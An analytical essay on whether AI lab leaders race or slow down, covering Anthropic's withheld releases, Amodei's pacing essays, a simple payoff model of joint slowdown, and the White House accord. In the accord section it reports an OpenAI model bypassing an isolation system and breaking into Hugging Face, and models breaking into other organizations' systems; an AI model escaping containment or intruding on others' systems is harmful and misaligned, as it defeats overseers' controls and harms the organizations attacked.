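Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It probably lost the chance to launch the first popular chatbot as a result. When it released Claude in March 2023, it explained that the gap between its model and what the public could already use had narrowed. Google had also held back its chatbots, and it released one that same month. Anthropic's founders were far more worried about AI than Larry Page reportedly was, yet both companies stopped holding back after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

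In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic lost sales, but it had a lead over its competitors, which is one of the conditions for delay in the policy it had written two months earlier. A company that supplied criminals with a powerful hacking tool would also face lawsuits and angry customers, so the decision didn't require any particular view of humanity's future.

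The best counterexample is Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Trump administration banned it from government contracts over the refusal, and OpenAI took the work. Competitive pressure should have made Anthropic give in, especially as it had cited competitors when it weakened its pause pledge three days before the ban. The most obvious explanation is Amodei's convictions, but these concern what governments may do with AI, not whether AI should replace people. The refusal was also narrow. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticized Anthropic for other military work, including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many civilians.

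A plausible reason Anthropic kept one promise that week and dropped another is that the two differ in what a company can achieve alone. Refusing to supply a weapon at least keeps Anthropic from building it, but pausing would only partly reduce the danger, since its rivals would go on training models that could cause the same catastrophe.

OpenAI has also made some sacrifices alone. It paused its most advanced training for eleven days in September 2026, and postponed its sale of shares until it could "make confident safety decisions". But it was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

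### Who would slow down if others did?

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a long essay calling for AI capabilities to improve more slowly (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that he had become convinced of this over the previous few months, partly because AI had begun to advance much faster that summer. Within nine hours, Musk, Altman and Hassabis had all backed him, according to Berkowitz (2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). In an interview released the same day, Altman said that companies needed to put egos and competition aside, and hinted that a joint plan might come soon (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*).

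Most of these offers depend on what others do. Amodei wants governments to help the labs coordinate, first in the United States, then among democracies, and eventually with authoritarian states. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. Hassabis said Amodei's direction was correct but the details needed work. Altman said pacing would be worth the downsides and that American competitive pressure should never justify recklessness. His position sounds less conditional, though he also expected progress to remain rapid.

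Amodei and Altman made one promise that didn't depend on what others did. Both committed their companies to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*). This access may help evaluators find problems sooner, but it doesn't by itself slow AI development.

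Other executives refused even a conditional slowdown. Zuckerberg said every lab already has the responsibility, incentive and ability to move at a safe pace on its own. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said market forces were enough and no new laws were needed. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but did not want a handful of companies to control it.

If competition drives labs' decisions, we would expect leaders to offer to slow down only if other labs do, because a lab that slows down alone bears the full loss and gets only part of the benefit. In Gan's model of three racing labs, a rule that applies to all three cuts the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, while restraint by one lab cuts it by 18. Suppose a leader values a safe future at 1 and a future in which AI has taken control at 0, and the company would lose 0.4 on the same scale by slowing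 down. A joint slowdown is worth 0.69 to this leader, more than the 0.4 lost. Slowing down alone is worth only 0.18, so the leader offers to slow down if the others do.

A leader who accepts replacement would have less reason to make the offer. If a future under AI control is worth 0.5 to that leader, the joint slowdown is worth about 0.35, which is less than the loss from slowing down. If the leader is indifferent, so that both futures are worth 1, a slowdown is worth nothing. The September offers are therefore some evidence that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and, despite the reports about his staff, Amodei are not indifferent to losing control to AI.

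The evidence is not strong, because a company that makes a conditional offer doesn't have to act until others accept it. A slowdown could also help a company commercially or politically. Anthropic was ahead and might have kept its lead, xAI was behind and might have caught up, and all of them faced voters who wanted Congress to act. David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they didn't, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture". His test is unfair to a leader who sincerely wants a joint slowdown but would refuse to go first.

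Competition also doesn't fully explain who refused. Zuckerberg could have offered to slow down if everyone else did, without harming Meta. He seems to think companies can manage the danger separately, and someone who believes this would see little reason for a joint slowdown, however much they valued human control. Huang has a simpler motive, since a slowdown could reduce demand for Nvidia's chips.

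### The White House accord

Zuckerberg and Huang signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, less than two weeks after Huamani reported their objections to a slowdown. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) lists the other signers as Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The accord is named after the term that Trump ordered federal agencies that day to use in place of "AI".

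In one page, the accord sets out four layers of oversight for each company:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do, in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and whether they behave as intended
- a dedicated team that makes sure the controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They left open the possibility of making these measures law, but accepted no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI. Deutscher points out that the companies already had several of these measures, and that such controls don't always work. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had first bypassed a system meant to isolate it from the internet.

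Executives who disagreed about slowing down could all sign the accord because it doesn't require anyone to slow down. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". Basu recounts that on the same day, OpenAI presented products designed to let AI work more independently. The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other organizations' systems.

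Gan doubts that labs would keep a voluntary promise about speed, because each lab would still gain by breaking it. In Gan's model, the race would slow under a common rule that binds every lab, or under complete openness, in which all labs publish their discoveries at once and none can get ahead. But labs have been moving away from openness, as Meta did when it kept its newest model private.

Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals that agree to limit what they develop may break laws against collusion. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wants a waiver from American antitrust rules. Without one, a lab that sincerely wanted a joint slowdown might have to settle for something as weak as the accord. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the laws Amodei proposed in November included a speed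 limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own development.

### Who chose the race?

Leaders helped create the competition between labs, so calling it the cause may understate their responsibility. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes, "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable," and adds that Amodei complains of a race to the bottom while running the company that is winning. Huamani and Chan (2026) note in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading labs could in theory slow down at any time.

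Leaders made at least three choices that added to the pressure they now cite. They started labs or took jobs running them. They raised enormous sums by promising investors huge returns, and Karpf notes that Anthropic was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. They also described their rivals as dangerous, which raises the factor called enmity in the race models. Musk and Altman said this about Google, Anthropic's founders said it about OpenAI, and nearly all of them now say it about China.

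Amodei accepts part of this argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", and that he once asked himself whether to work in the field at all. He concluded that staying out would deprive people of AI's benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments. Any one founder could reasonably say this, because the others would have gone ahead anyway. But when several founders reason the same way, each founder's decision to go ahead becomes part of the others' excuse for doing the same.

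Indifference to human replacement did not drive most of these choices. OpenAI's founders, Musk at xAI and Anthropic's founders all said they were entering the race because they feared what AI would do in someone else's hands. If leaders' attitudes helped cause the race, the people who contributed most were those who wanted to protect humanity and trusted themselves to do it.

Leaders also have some choice in how they interpret competition once they are in it. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic says it will often lack the information to know whether its conditions for delay apply and have to use its judgment. An executive who wants to keep going can usually find signs that a rival is close behind and careless. One who dreads losing control to AI has more reason to look for evidence that there is enough time to stop.
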